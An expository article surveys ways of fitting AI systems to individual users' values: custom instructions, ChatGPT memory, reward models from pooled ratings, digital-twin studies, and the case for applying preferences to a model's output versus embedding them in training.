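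Developers' own documents can help check his description of the products, but his conclusion doesn't automatically follow from that description. A model that reads enough notes about someone might predict their judgments well without retraining, just as a new secretary can learn a lot about an employer from old letters. Researchers have tested this by giving models long records of real people's answers and asking the models to predict the same people's other answers.

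### Instructions

The simplest way to tell a system what someone wants is to write it down. The system puts the instruction before the user's question, and the model reads both. ChatGPT users can save custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance on what the chatbot should know and how it should respond. The umbrella hater could tell the assistant to suggest an umbrella only when the chance of rain is at least 40 percent. Such an instruction is encoded judgment, so it covers only what the user thought to mention.

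Instructions are central to OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the revision announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. "Ordinarily" allows for exceptions, so the model still has to predict some of the person's judgment. If the umbrella hater wrote only "remind me to take an umbrella if it might rain", a literal assistant would send a reminder even if the chance of rain was 2 percent.

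Instructions can make agents differ more than the people behind them do. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Alex Imas and his coauthors Lee and Misra asked people to write prompts for AI agents, which then negotiated for them in an experimental marketplace. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other, though one might expect using the same model for all the bargaining to make deals more alike. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a competition with 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that prompting strategy was a central influence on the results.

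A user's instructions strongly affect what an agent does, but the variation they add may have little to do with what users want. Suppose two people are selling bicycles, and each would accept $100 but wants as much as possible. One tells the agent to get a good price. The other tells it to open at $180 and never go below $140. The second agent may earn much more, or fail to sell the bicycle at all, although both sellers have the same payoffs. In person, the first seller might have noticed that the buyer was keen and held out for more.

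People may also describe the preferences they would like to have, as in Imas's later experiment. In the lottery study described earlier, people's prompts conveyed their preferences less well than their choices did. A model that treats instructions as the clearest signal of what a person wants will usually follow such prompts as written.

### Memory

Memory saves users from writing everything down. The system stores past conversations or notes from them. When the user asks something new, it searches this material for anything relevant and adds it to the question. The same model that serves everyone else then reads the expanded question and answers it.

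When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT usually saved a note only if the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. The notes also went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that reads many conversations and keeps an updated summary of the user. For example, if a note says the user is going to Singapore, the process changes it after the trip to say the user went there. ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

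This is more elaborate than the "little memory" Bryan described, but it works the way he said. Neither of OpenAI's documents mentions retraining the model for an individual user. OpenAI may train on people's chats if they leave the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, but that changes the model everyone shares. The documents support Bryan's description of ChatGPT as of autumn 2026, but they can't confirm what he said about other developers' models.

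Tech Times' *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the AI, rather than the user, had initiated. The entries often included psychological or personal information. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit some details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Users can therefore only partly check how the system understands their values.

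OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT follows preferences it has already learned. For instance, if a user mentions being vegetarian in one conversation and later asks for help planning meals, the test checks whether the suggestions are vegetarian. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026. Its score for recalling facts about the user rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, and its score for accuracy over long periods rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent.

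These are large gains in a year, although ChatGPT still falls short on more than a quarter of the preference test. But the vegetarian test is easy in one respect, because the user has stated a rule that allows no trade-offs. Another of OpenAI's examples is a traveller who enjoys a quiet dinner more than a crowded bar. The system can use a note of that preference to choose a restaurant when it knows how noisy each place will be. But if the restaurant with better food has a 30 percent chance of being noisy, the system also needs to know how much noise would bother this traveller compared with a worse meal, which the note doesn't record.

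### Learning from many people's ratings

Developers also train their models on ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The usual formula is

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, which may cost it some flexibility.

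If the ratings come from many people, the scores blend their values. Suppose 70 percent of raters resemble the first walker in the umbrella example, who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 20 percent. The other 30 percent dislike carrying umbrellas and take one only when the chance is at least 40 percent. All the raters compare "take it" with "leave it" for a day with a 25 percent chance of rain. Seventy percent prefer "take it", so the reward model scores that advice higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

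The formula treats this result as if it came from a single person who would choose "take it" seven times out of ten, but none of the raters would ever change their answer. Unless the developers record who gave which rating, they can't tell firm disagreement between people from random error by one person. The finished system would advise everyone to take the umbrella, which would be wrong for everyone who hates umbrellas.

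Comparisons like these also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to the other. Taking the umbrella is worth 8 to the first kind of rater and 6 to the haters, while leaving it at home is worth 7.5 to both. If we can compare payoffs between people, taking it is worth 7.4 on average, slightly less than leaving it. The reward model still scores taking it higher because more people prefer to take it.

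A developer could fit a separate reward model to each user's own ratings, but few people would rate enough answers. A cheaper approach is to use everyone's ratings to learn the values of a few types of user, and then to work out which mixture of types a new user resembles. The score of an answer for that user is

r(answer) = w₁r₁(answer) + w₂r₂(answer) + …

The types' scores, r₁ and r₂, are the same for all users, so the system only has to learn the user's weights, w₁ and w₂.

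This can take few examples. Suppose a new user leaves the umbrella at home when there is a 30 percent chance of rain, and that people of both types follow their threshold 90 percent of the time. The probability that the user is an umbrella hater rises from 30 to 79 percent, and a second such choice raises it to 97 percent. The method works less well for someone who doesn't fit any type. A user with a threshold of 33 percent would usually leave the umbrella at home at a 30 percent chance of rain, like an umbrella hater, and take it at 35 percent, like the first walker.

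Per-user fine-tuning, the method Bryan had in mind, continues the model's training on one person's data. To save computing power, developers can leave the shared model as it is and train a small set of extra parameters for each user. The person's tastes can then influence every answer, even when the system finds no relevant note. But most people provide little data, and the training may pick up their mistakes or favourite topics along with their values. If a user changes their mind, removing one preference from trained parameters is also much harder than deleting a note.

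### Digital twins and people's own consistency

A digital twin is a model built to answer questions as a particular real person would. Researchers usually make one by putting the person's earlier answers into a language model's prompt, which is similar to a chatbot's memory but with unusually thorough notes. Much of this research builds on a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed more than 1,000 people. Their twins predicted the participants' answers to a long-running US social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

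Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, created a public dataset for studies of this kind. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about things such as their personality, finances, attitude to risk and willingness to buy 40 products at various prices. Each person took almost two and a half hours to answer. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions for the twins to predict, and asked the participants those questions again at least about two weeks later.

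An exact match scores 100 percent and the largest possible error scores 0. On a scale of 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83 percent. The twins averaged 71.72 percent, compared with 81.72 percent for the participants' own second answers and 59.17 percent for random guesses.

Toubia and colleagues divide the twins' accuracy by people's own consistency and report a ratio of about 88 percent. But random guessing scores 72 percent on the same measure. The twins covered 12.55 of the 22.55 points between random guessing and people's own consistency, or about 56 percent.

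A very good twin could predict people's answers better than they reproduce them, so people's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy either. Suppose someone is 80 percent likely to say yes each time they are asked a question. Their answers on two occasions will match 68 percent of the time, but a system that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time. None of the twins in this study beat people's own consistency, and the best of about a dozen versions scored 71.92 percent.

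Some of the errors concerned values. One question described a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of their twins did. Economists could disagree about whether the refusals show a mistake or a real aversion to causing harm by acting, but either way the twins failed to predict most of them. An assistant based on these twins would choose the vaccine for many people who would refuse it, without detecting the disagreement.

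### Accurate on average, but about whom?

A good accuracy score doesn't show that a twin has learned anything about the person it models. The table gives four people's answers on a scale of 1 to 7 and three sets of predictions.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | | |
| Same guess for everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0 |
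| Right order, all too high | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Ana and Dev swapped | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | −1 |

The first two sets of predictions are equally accurate. The first matches the group's average exactly but doesn't show how the four people differ, while the second gets the average wrong but ranks the people perfectly. A company could use the first to estimate how many people will buy a product at $10. An assistant choosing for Ana needs predictions that reflect how she differs from the others.

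Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, measured accuracy and correlation on new questions. They ran 19 further studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 panel, measuring 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, politics, luxury goods and job applications. They then compared digital twins given all of a person's earlier answers with versions of the same model given less information.

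| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy came from what the model had already learned about people in general. Adding a person's full record raised accuracy by only 0.014, and the first two rows do not differ significantly in accuracy. The full record did raise the correlation, to 0.197, but at that level a person whose twin's answer is in the top half has only about a 56 percent chance of being in the top half too. By comparison, most of the retest correlations for time and risk preferences described earlier were about 0.5 or higher.

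The twins' answers were also too alike, varying less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave when it knew nothing about the person than to the person's real answers. The twins were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their correlations with people were weaker on political questions and on questions where people want to look good. These results suggest that a personal assistant would find it hardest to serve people with unusual values, who have the most to gain from one.

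*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality questionnaires. It gave models either a person's own writing or their true scores on five main personality traits. Many models had low average errors because they stayed close to typical answers. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

Digital twins can reproduce the overall result of an experiment without predicting how any particular person will respond. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. In one, participants read about the same choice described in terms of either gains or losses. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, which is fairly close. But among participants who read the same wording, the correlation between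 people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so a person's own twin predicted their answer hardly any better than another participant's twin would have.

Across the experiments, the median correlation of this kind was 0.028. Correlations this low limit the use of twins even for researchers interested only in averages. The share of participants that predictions can replace is at most the square of the correlation, so a study missing a tenth of its participants needs a correlation of about 0.32 to make up for them. The highest correlation in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26.

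Wang and colleagues gave the models an easier test with questions about how hostile Democrats and Republicans think the other side is, because a person's party is directly relevant to the answers. GPT-5.4's average error on four group results was 23.3 points, roughly half the 44.8 points of the older GPT-4.1-mini but still large, since the true results averaged about 30 points. The correlation for individuals rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. In the Qwen family of models, the newer version was better at the group results and slightly worse at individuals.

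### Why one study did much better

Much higher correlations are possible. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, made digital twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. They gave three freely available models up to 766 of each person's answers and asked the models to predict another 183. The best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.590. At that correlation, if a twin's answer is in the top half, there is a 70 percent chance that the person's own answer is too.

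Personal information also made a larger difference here. Qwen 3's correlation rose from 0.299 with only demographic facts to 0.590 with all the answers. Most of the improvement came from the first three-quarters of the questions. Choosing the questions that best distinguished people worked no better than choosing at random.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results. The German researchers drew their 183 test questions at random from the same survey as the 766, so many covered closely related matters. Many concerned migration, housing, employment and income, and only about 7 of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model given someone's job and rent can estimate their income well. This is useful to a company filling gaps in its customer records, but it is mostly prediction of facts and is weak evidence of whether the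 model could learn the person's payoffs.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compares company finance chiefs' answers about their expectations with those of their AI twins. Even in this narrow professional setting, the twins did best when they had the same person's answers to earlier surveys, and they were weak for people answering for the first time. The answers were mainly about what the finance chiefs expected to happen, so a twin could predict them well without learning how its person would weigh one result against another.

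### Which information about a person helps?

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, November 2026) comes closest to testing prediction and judgment separately. In an experiment with 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel, a model rewrote each person's survey answers as a three-part profile. The first part covered background, including what the person knows and believes. The second covered how the person makes decisions, such as how carefully they think and which errors they tend to make. The third covered what the person values, including their budget, attitude to risk, patience, generosity and willingness to pay. Two small versions of GPT-5.4 then used these profiles to predict answers the researchers had held back.

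The full profile was about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the original survey answers. Most of the gain came from the part on values. Adding it to the other two parts improved accuracy by 1.44 points for the smaller model and 1.22 for the larger. It helped most with decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price, where accuracy rose by 3.40 and 2.60 points respectively. Adding the part on how people make decisions to the other two did not significantly improve accuracy.

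This fits the economists' division, since a purchase at a known price depends mainly on what the product is worth to the buyer. But the gains are small. Ye and colleagues also did not compare the part on values with an equally long passage about something else, so some of the benefit may have come from more relevant information of any kind. Purchases made up a third of the answers they scored, and when they weighted the 17 tasks equally, the full profile's overall advantage over the original answers remained significant only for the larger model.

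Rewriting a person's record can also lose information, which matters for chatbots that keep summaries of their users. Toubia and colleagues found that replacing the full record with a summary lowered accuracy from 71.72 to 68.02 percent. In the German study, every model was more accurate with all the original questions and answers than with a written description based on them. Peng and colleagues, however, found that a summary a tenth as long as the record worked about as well, perhaps because their summaries included how each person's scores ranked against other people's.

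Bryan gave the lack of fine-tuning as one reason models don't take over more judgment. The twin studies support his view that notes alone reveal too little about a person, but they give less support to fine-tuning as the remedy. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 training samples, and it scored 69.61 percent, about 2 points below the same model with the person's answers in its prompt. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 all did no better overall than ordinary GPT-4.1. They also tested Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices from psychology experiments, and it did worse.

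Each of these was a single model trained on many people's data, so it could have learned how people in general differ from an ordinary chatbot without learning much about any one of them. A fair test of Bryan's suggestion would fine-tune a separate copy on each person's answers and compare it with a shared model that had the same answers in its prompt. It is not obvious which would do better with only a few hundred answers from each person.

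## Should values be trained into a prediction model or applied to its output?

Suppose a bank knows that a missed fraud costs it 9 and a wrongly refused payment costs it 1. Its engineers can build those costs into the model's training or apply them to its output. With preference embedding, they put the costs into the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. With post-processing, they train the model only to estimate the probability of fraud, and the bank then refuses every payment with an estimate at or above 10 percent, the threshold set by its costs.

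### The same decisions by two routes

A common loss function charges a model −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. To embed the bank's costs, engineers multiply this charge by a weight, w₁ for fraudulent payments and w₀ for legitimate ones. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that a model whose belief is q then minimizes its expected loss by reporting

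s(q) = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With weights of 9 and 1, the model gives a payment a score of 32 percent if its unweighted probability of fraud is 5 percent, 50 percent if it is 10 percent, and 79 percent if it is 30 percent. If the bank refuses every payment with a score of at least 50 percent, it refuses the same payments as it would with unweighted probabilities and the 10 percent threshold.

The bank could also invert the formula to recover the probabilities. If the model's probability estimates were fixed, it wouldn't matter whether the bank put the costs in the loss function or applied them to the model's output. But engineers use the loss function to train the model, so changing it can change which differences between payments the model learns to detect.

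### Training with and without the weights

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. They trained one set of models with errors on pneumonia images weighted 99 times as heavily as errors on any other class. They trained another set without weights, then adjusted its predictions using a multiclass version of the formula above. They judged both sets by the weighted loss on separate test images.

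The first set had a higher loss at every epoch (pass through the training data) in all five runs, even though it was trained on the same measure that the researchers used to judge it. They found the same pattern on average for three other chest conditions and for the two CIFAR datasets, which are standard collections of small images. For CIFAR, they gave the extra weight to the hardest class.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classification utility |
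|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

For every class except infiltration, the worst run of post-processing had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The last column measures the final labels instead of the probabilities, with more credit for correct labels in the emphasized class. The gains in that column are mostly small, because a better probability often leads to the same label. The cat models had the largest percentage reduction in loss, but both losses were close to zero and the labels hardly improved.

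Without the adjustment, the unweighted pneumonia predictions in Autor and colleagues' study did worse than those from weighted training. Earlier work by three of the same researchers, on models that only classified X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, found that weighting had a significant but economically small effect. The researchers think the harm from weighting grows with the complexity of the task.

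### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by separating two tasks that a model is trained to do. It must learn to tell cases apart and choose what to report given what it has learned. Weighting the loss gives the right incentive for choosing what to report, but it can weaken the incentive to learn.

In a simpler case with two classes, suppose half of a set of X-rays show pneumonia, and the loss weights are 1.98 for those images and 0.02 for the rest, a ratio of 99 to 1. A model that reports a 50 percent chance of pneumonia for every image has an average loss of 0.69, with or without the weights. Under the weighted loss, it can cut this to 0.06 by reporting 99 percent for every image, without learning anything about them. Under the ordinary loss, it can improve only by learning to tell the images apart.

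Once the model outputs high probabilities for everyone, further learning brings little reward. If it learns that one patient has a 30 percent chance of pneumonia and another a 70 percent chance, its best outputs are 97.7 and 99.6 percent. Making all the weights larger would not help, because engineers would normally slow training to compensate. But weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might do better on tasks where early learning is very easy.

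Weighting may also have done harm by leaving most images with little influence on training. Cats make up a tenth of CIFAR-10 but carried about 92 percent of the total weight. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted training uses the data more efficiently, but reject it because unweighted predictions did worse without the adjustment. However, unadjusted predictions would score badly on the weighted loss however much the model had learned, because their probabilities for pneumonia are too low for that measure. The experiments therefore provide weaker evidence for why post-processing worked better than for the fact that it did.

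### Why later adjustment can't separate merged cases

A model that has learned less can cost the bank money even if its probabilities are correct on average. Suppose half of the bank's payments have a 5 percent chance of fraud and half have a 30 percent chance. A model that separates them lets the bank approve the first group, at an expected cost of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, and refuse the second, at an expected cost of 0.70 × 1 = 0.70. The average cost per payment is 0.575.

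| What the model does | Probability in the lower group | Probability in the higher group | Bank's decision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the payments | 5% | 30% | Approve lower, refuse higher | 0.575 |
| Puts some in the wrong group | 8% | 27% | Approve lower, refuse higher | 0.725 |
| Puts more in the wrong group | 12% | 23% | Refuse both | 0.825 |
| Merges them all | 17.5% | 17.5% | Refuse all | 0.825 |

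If the model merges all the payments at 17.5 percent, the bank's best option is to refuse them all, at a cost of 0.825. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because approving them all would cost 1.575. No later adjustment can recover the 0.25 lost by merging, since the output no longer shows which payments were safer.

Gans notes that the penalties engineers use to keep models simple pull predictions towards the middle. Suppose a model gave a score of 12 percent to every payment with a true risk of 5 percent, and 23 percent to every payment with a true risk of 30 percent. The bank could check past outcomes and replace the two scores with the true risks. It loses information only when the penalties also make the model give the same score to payments with different risks.

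### When is it better to keep values out of training?

Gans asks when preference-free training is best for every decision someone might make with the predictions. The analysis describes a trained model by how its beliefs, Q, are spread across cases. A model that has learned nothing gives every case the average probability, while a perfect one gives each case 0 or 1. Training chooses the spread that minimizes

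E[H(Q)] + C(Q)

Here H(q) is the lowest expected loss a model can achieve when its belief is q. It falls as beliefs approach 0 or 1, so learning more lowers the expected loss. C(Q) is the cost of learning more, for example because data or computing power is limited.

The main condition, a diminishing value of information, is that embedding preferences must reduce the reward for learning, and reduce it more for more informative models. With two outcomes, this holds if the embedded version of H minus the preference-free version is a convex function of q (one that curves upwards). Gans also assumes that one of the trained models is always a blurred version of the other, so that we can rank them by how informative they are.

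Under these conditions, the embedded model's beliefs are a contraction of the preference-free model's, meaning that they have the same average but lie closer together. Gans proves this from the fact that each model is the best one for its own loss, so neither could do better with the other's beliefs. This gives two inequalities, and adding them cancels the learning costs and shows that the extra loss due to embedding is no larger for the embedded model than for the preference-free one. Since that extra loss grows as beliefs spread out, the embedded model can't have the wider spread.

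The separation result follows from the contraction. Anyone who chooses the best action for each belief does at least as well with more informative beliefs, as the bank did when its model kept the two groups apart. For every such decision, training a model without preferences and applying them to its output is therefore at least as good as embedding them in training. This includes decisions the engineers never considered.

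In one of Gans's worked examples, embedding can vary from none to full. Suppose 20 percent of payments are fraudulent and the cost parameter for learning is 20. Without embedding, the model identifies some payments as certainly honest and gives the rest a 45 percent chance of fraud. Halfway to full embedding, it identifies fewer payments as certainly honest and gives the rest a 32.5 percent chance. With full embedding, it learns nothing and gives every payment a 20 percent chance. The average cost to our bank rises from 0.24 to 0.42 and then to 0.80.

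### A warning about the weights

Gans warns that some common weightings violate the diminishing-value condition. The formula for s(q) depends only on the ratio of the weights, but the reward for learning also depends on their size, because C(Q) stays the same when the weights grow. For the weighted loss above, the reward for slightly more informative beliefs around q, compared with unweighted training, is

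w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + qw₁)

The table applies this to three pairs of weights that all imply the bank's 10 percent threshold.

| Weights (legitimate, fraudulent) | At q = 5% | At q = 10% | At q = 30% | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.53 | Only above 10% |
| 1 and 9 | 6.43 | 5.00 | 2.65 | No |

An engineer might well start with weights of 1 and 9. With these weights, embedding increases the reward for learning at every belief, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid it. The middle pair of weights averages 1, like the weights in the CIFAR experiments. This pair strengthens the incentive to learn about payments below the threshold and weakens the incentive to learn about those above it.

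The theorem also doesn't fit the experiments neatly. It is simplest with two outcomes, but earlier work found only small effects in that case and clearer ones in tasks with ten or more classes. Gans extends the result to such tasks, but the assumption that the models can be ranked is then much stronger. Engineers can check for a contraction directly by training both models, calibrating their probabilities and comparing how widely these spread. If neither set is consistently more spread out, Gans's explanation doesn't apply.

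### When the model is too simple

Researchers who study planning and logistics often recommend training on the decision itself. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. A driver who relies on the straight line that best predicts the second route's cost would switch routes when the measure of conditions reaches about 4, but should switch at about 1. A line with larger errors overall puts the switch at the right point and leads to nearly optimal choices.

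No straight line fits these costs everywhere, so it helps to make the line accurate where the decision changes. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that training on the cost of decisions makes large losses less likely when the model is sufficiently wrong. When the model is nearly right, estimating first and deciding afterwards can be better. In the transport experiments in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026), a linear model trained for the decision led to better decisions than a competing model when the true costs were nonlinear, even though its predictions were worse.

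This is a good reason to embed costs in a simple model that serves one stable purpose, but a weaker reason to embed them in a large neural network, which can fit many more patterns. The line that suits this driver is accurate only near 1, so it would also mislead a driver whose alternative route cost 3.

### When people find probabilities hard to use

The separation result assumes that people use probabilities correctly and without effort. Gans drops this assumption, partly because of Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' radiologists, who did no better on average when they had AI predictions. In the revised model, a user can either ignore a tool or pay a mental cost that rises with the amount of information in its output. Among tools that people do use, embedding wins if

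mental cost per unit of information × information saved > value lost through worse decisions

Suppose a preference-free model gives half of the bank's payments a 5 percent chance of fraud, a quarter 20 percent and a quarter 40 percent, and the bank refuses the last two groups. An embedded model that merged those two groups at 30 percent would lead to the same decisions, so it would be better for this bank if telling them apart takes staff any mental effort. Embedding can also be better if people would ignore the more detailed tool but use the simpler one.

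A second bank, for which a missed fraud costs only 3, has a threshold of 25 percent, so it would want to approve the payments with a 20 percent chance of fraud. The merged model would make it refuse them, raising its average cost from 0.375 to 0.425.

The reversal also depends on users having to work with the output in the form the model produces. Gans points out that a designer could keep the detailed model and have software turn its probabilities into risk bands or recommendations. The first bank's staff could then see only "approve" or "refuse", while the second bank applied its own threshold to the same model's probabilities. If the radiologists ignored the AI because they trusted their own reading more, a simpler output might not have helped.

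### What training on human feedback fixes in place

Gans treats training from human feedback as preference embedding in a language model. The training raises the reward r, learned from many people's ratings, without letting the model move too far from its original behaviour. The best solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/k)

A smaller k means stronger training. If the reward correctly measures what users want, and they all want the same thing, this training never makes the average answer worse.

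Training values into a model can make it less flexible when users want different things. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a brief answer or a thorough one. The brief answer scores 0.9 for clarity and 0.4 for completeness, while the thorough one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The reward gives clarity a weight of 0.7 and completeness 0.3, but one user would reverse those weights.

| | Chance of the brief answer | Value by the reward's weights | Value to the other user |
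|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.685 | 0.665 |
| Moderate training (k = 0.1) | 79% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Strong training (k = 0.02) | Over 99% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Selecting an answer for each user | Depends on the user | 0.75 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the system generates both answers and selects one after learning what the user wants. Gans proves that such a system beats a strongly trained one on average whenever there is some chance that the user's weights favour a different answer. But generating several answers takes time and computing power, and the system has to know the user's weights. Digital twins have a poor record at predicting individuals, which suggests that the system often won't know them. Training on shared values may then be the best option, especially for requests where most people want much the same thing.

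Strong training also magnifies mistakes in the reward. In another of Gans's examples, a poor answer mistakenly earns the highest reward. The model rarely gives this answer at first, and its answers have, on average, a 74 percent chance of being acceptable. As training gets stronger, the model gives the poor answer almost every time, and the average falls towards 40 percent.

Experiments support the claim about flexibility. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that current post-training, the stage that includes learning from feedback, helps on many tasks with a single correct answer, but can make models less able to adapt to examples in the prompt and narrows the range of their answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that stronger training pressure made these losses greater, as Gans's model predicts for a smaller k. Because post-training also includes other methods, these results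 don't isolate the effect of learning from feedback. The losses may be avoidable, since *Spectrum Tuning* introduces a form of post-training that improves both adaptability and range.

### When users' values differ or are unknown

The difficulty of learning utility functions is a reason to keep prediction separate from values. A bank that is unsure how much a missed fraud costs can change its decision threshold when it finds out, without retraining the model. A company that sells fraud predictions to many banks can give them all the same probabilities and let each bank apply its own costs.

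Medicine has the same need, because clinicians may want different thresholds for different patients. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* studied several ways of giving rare outcomes more influence in training. They made the risks estimated by logistic regression models far too high, without making the models better at ranking patients by risk. A doctor who treated such an estimate as a true probability might send a patient with an ovarian tumour to specialized surgery too readily. Researchers still use these corrections. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* found that all its models overestimated the risk of death after an aggressive correction, and that recalibrating them helped.

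Computer scientists working on omniprediction study how well one model can serve users who assign different losses to the same mistakes. The true probability would work for all of them, but *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes that it is unattainable in most settings. An omnipredictor instead aims for output that, once adjusted for each user's losses, does about as well as the best rule in some comparison group, such as all linear rules. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) reports that, for a broad class of losses, the error falls with more data almost as fast as when learning for a single loss, so in theory serving many users need not take much more data than serving one.

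Some language models already take their users' values as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that read a developer's safety policy each time they classify a message, so the developer can change the policy without retraining. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*, these models need a lot of computing power and may not always outperform a conventional classifier.

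When users ask a question, they could also say how bad a wrong answer would be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions include a confidence target, t, and that a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a target of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points, so a user for whom a wrong answer is 9 times as bad as a right one is good could ask for that target.

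A model can follow such an instruction only if it accurately estimates its chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a scoring rule doesn't guarantee this. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o declined to answer more often when its confidence was lower, even without a stated threshold. Researchers are trying to train a single model to follow any confidence target a user states, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an argument that a model of limited capacity can't perform optimally at every error penalty at once.
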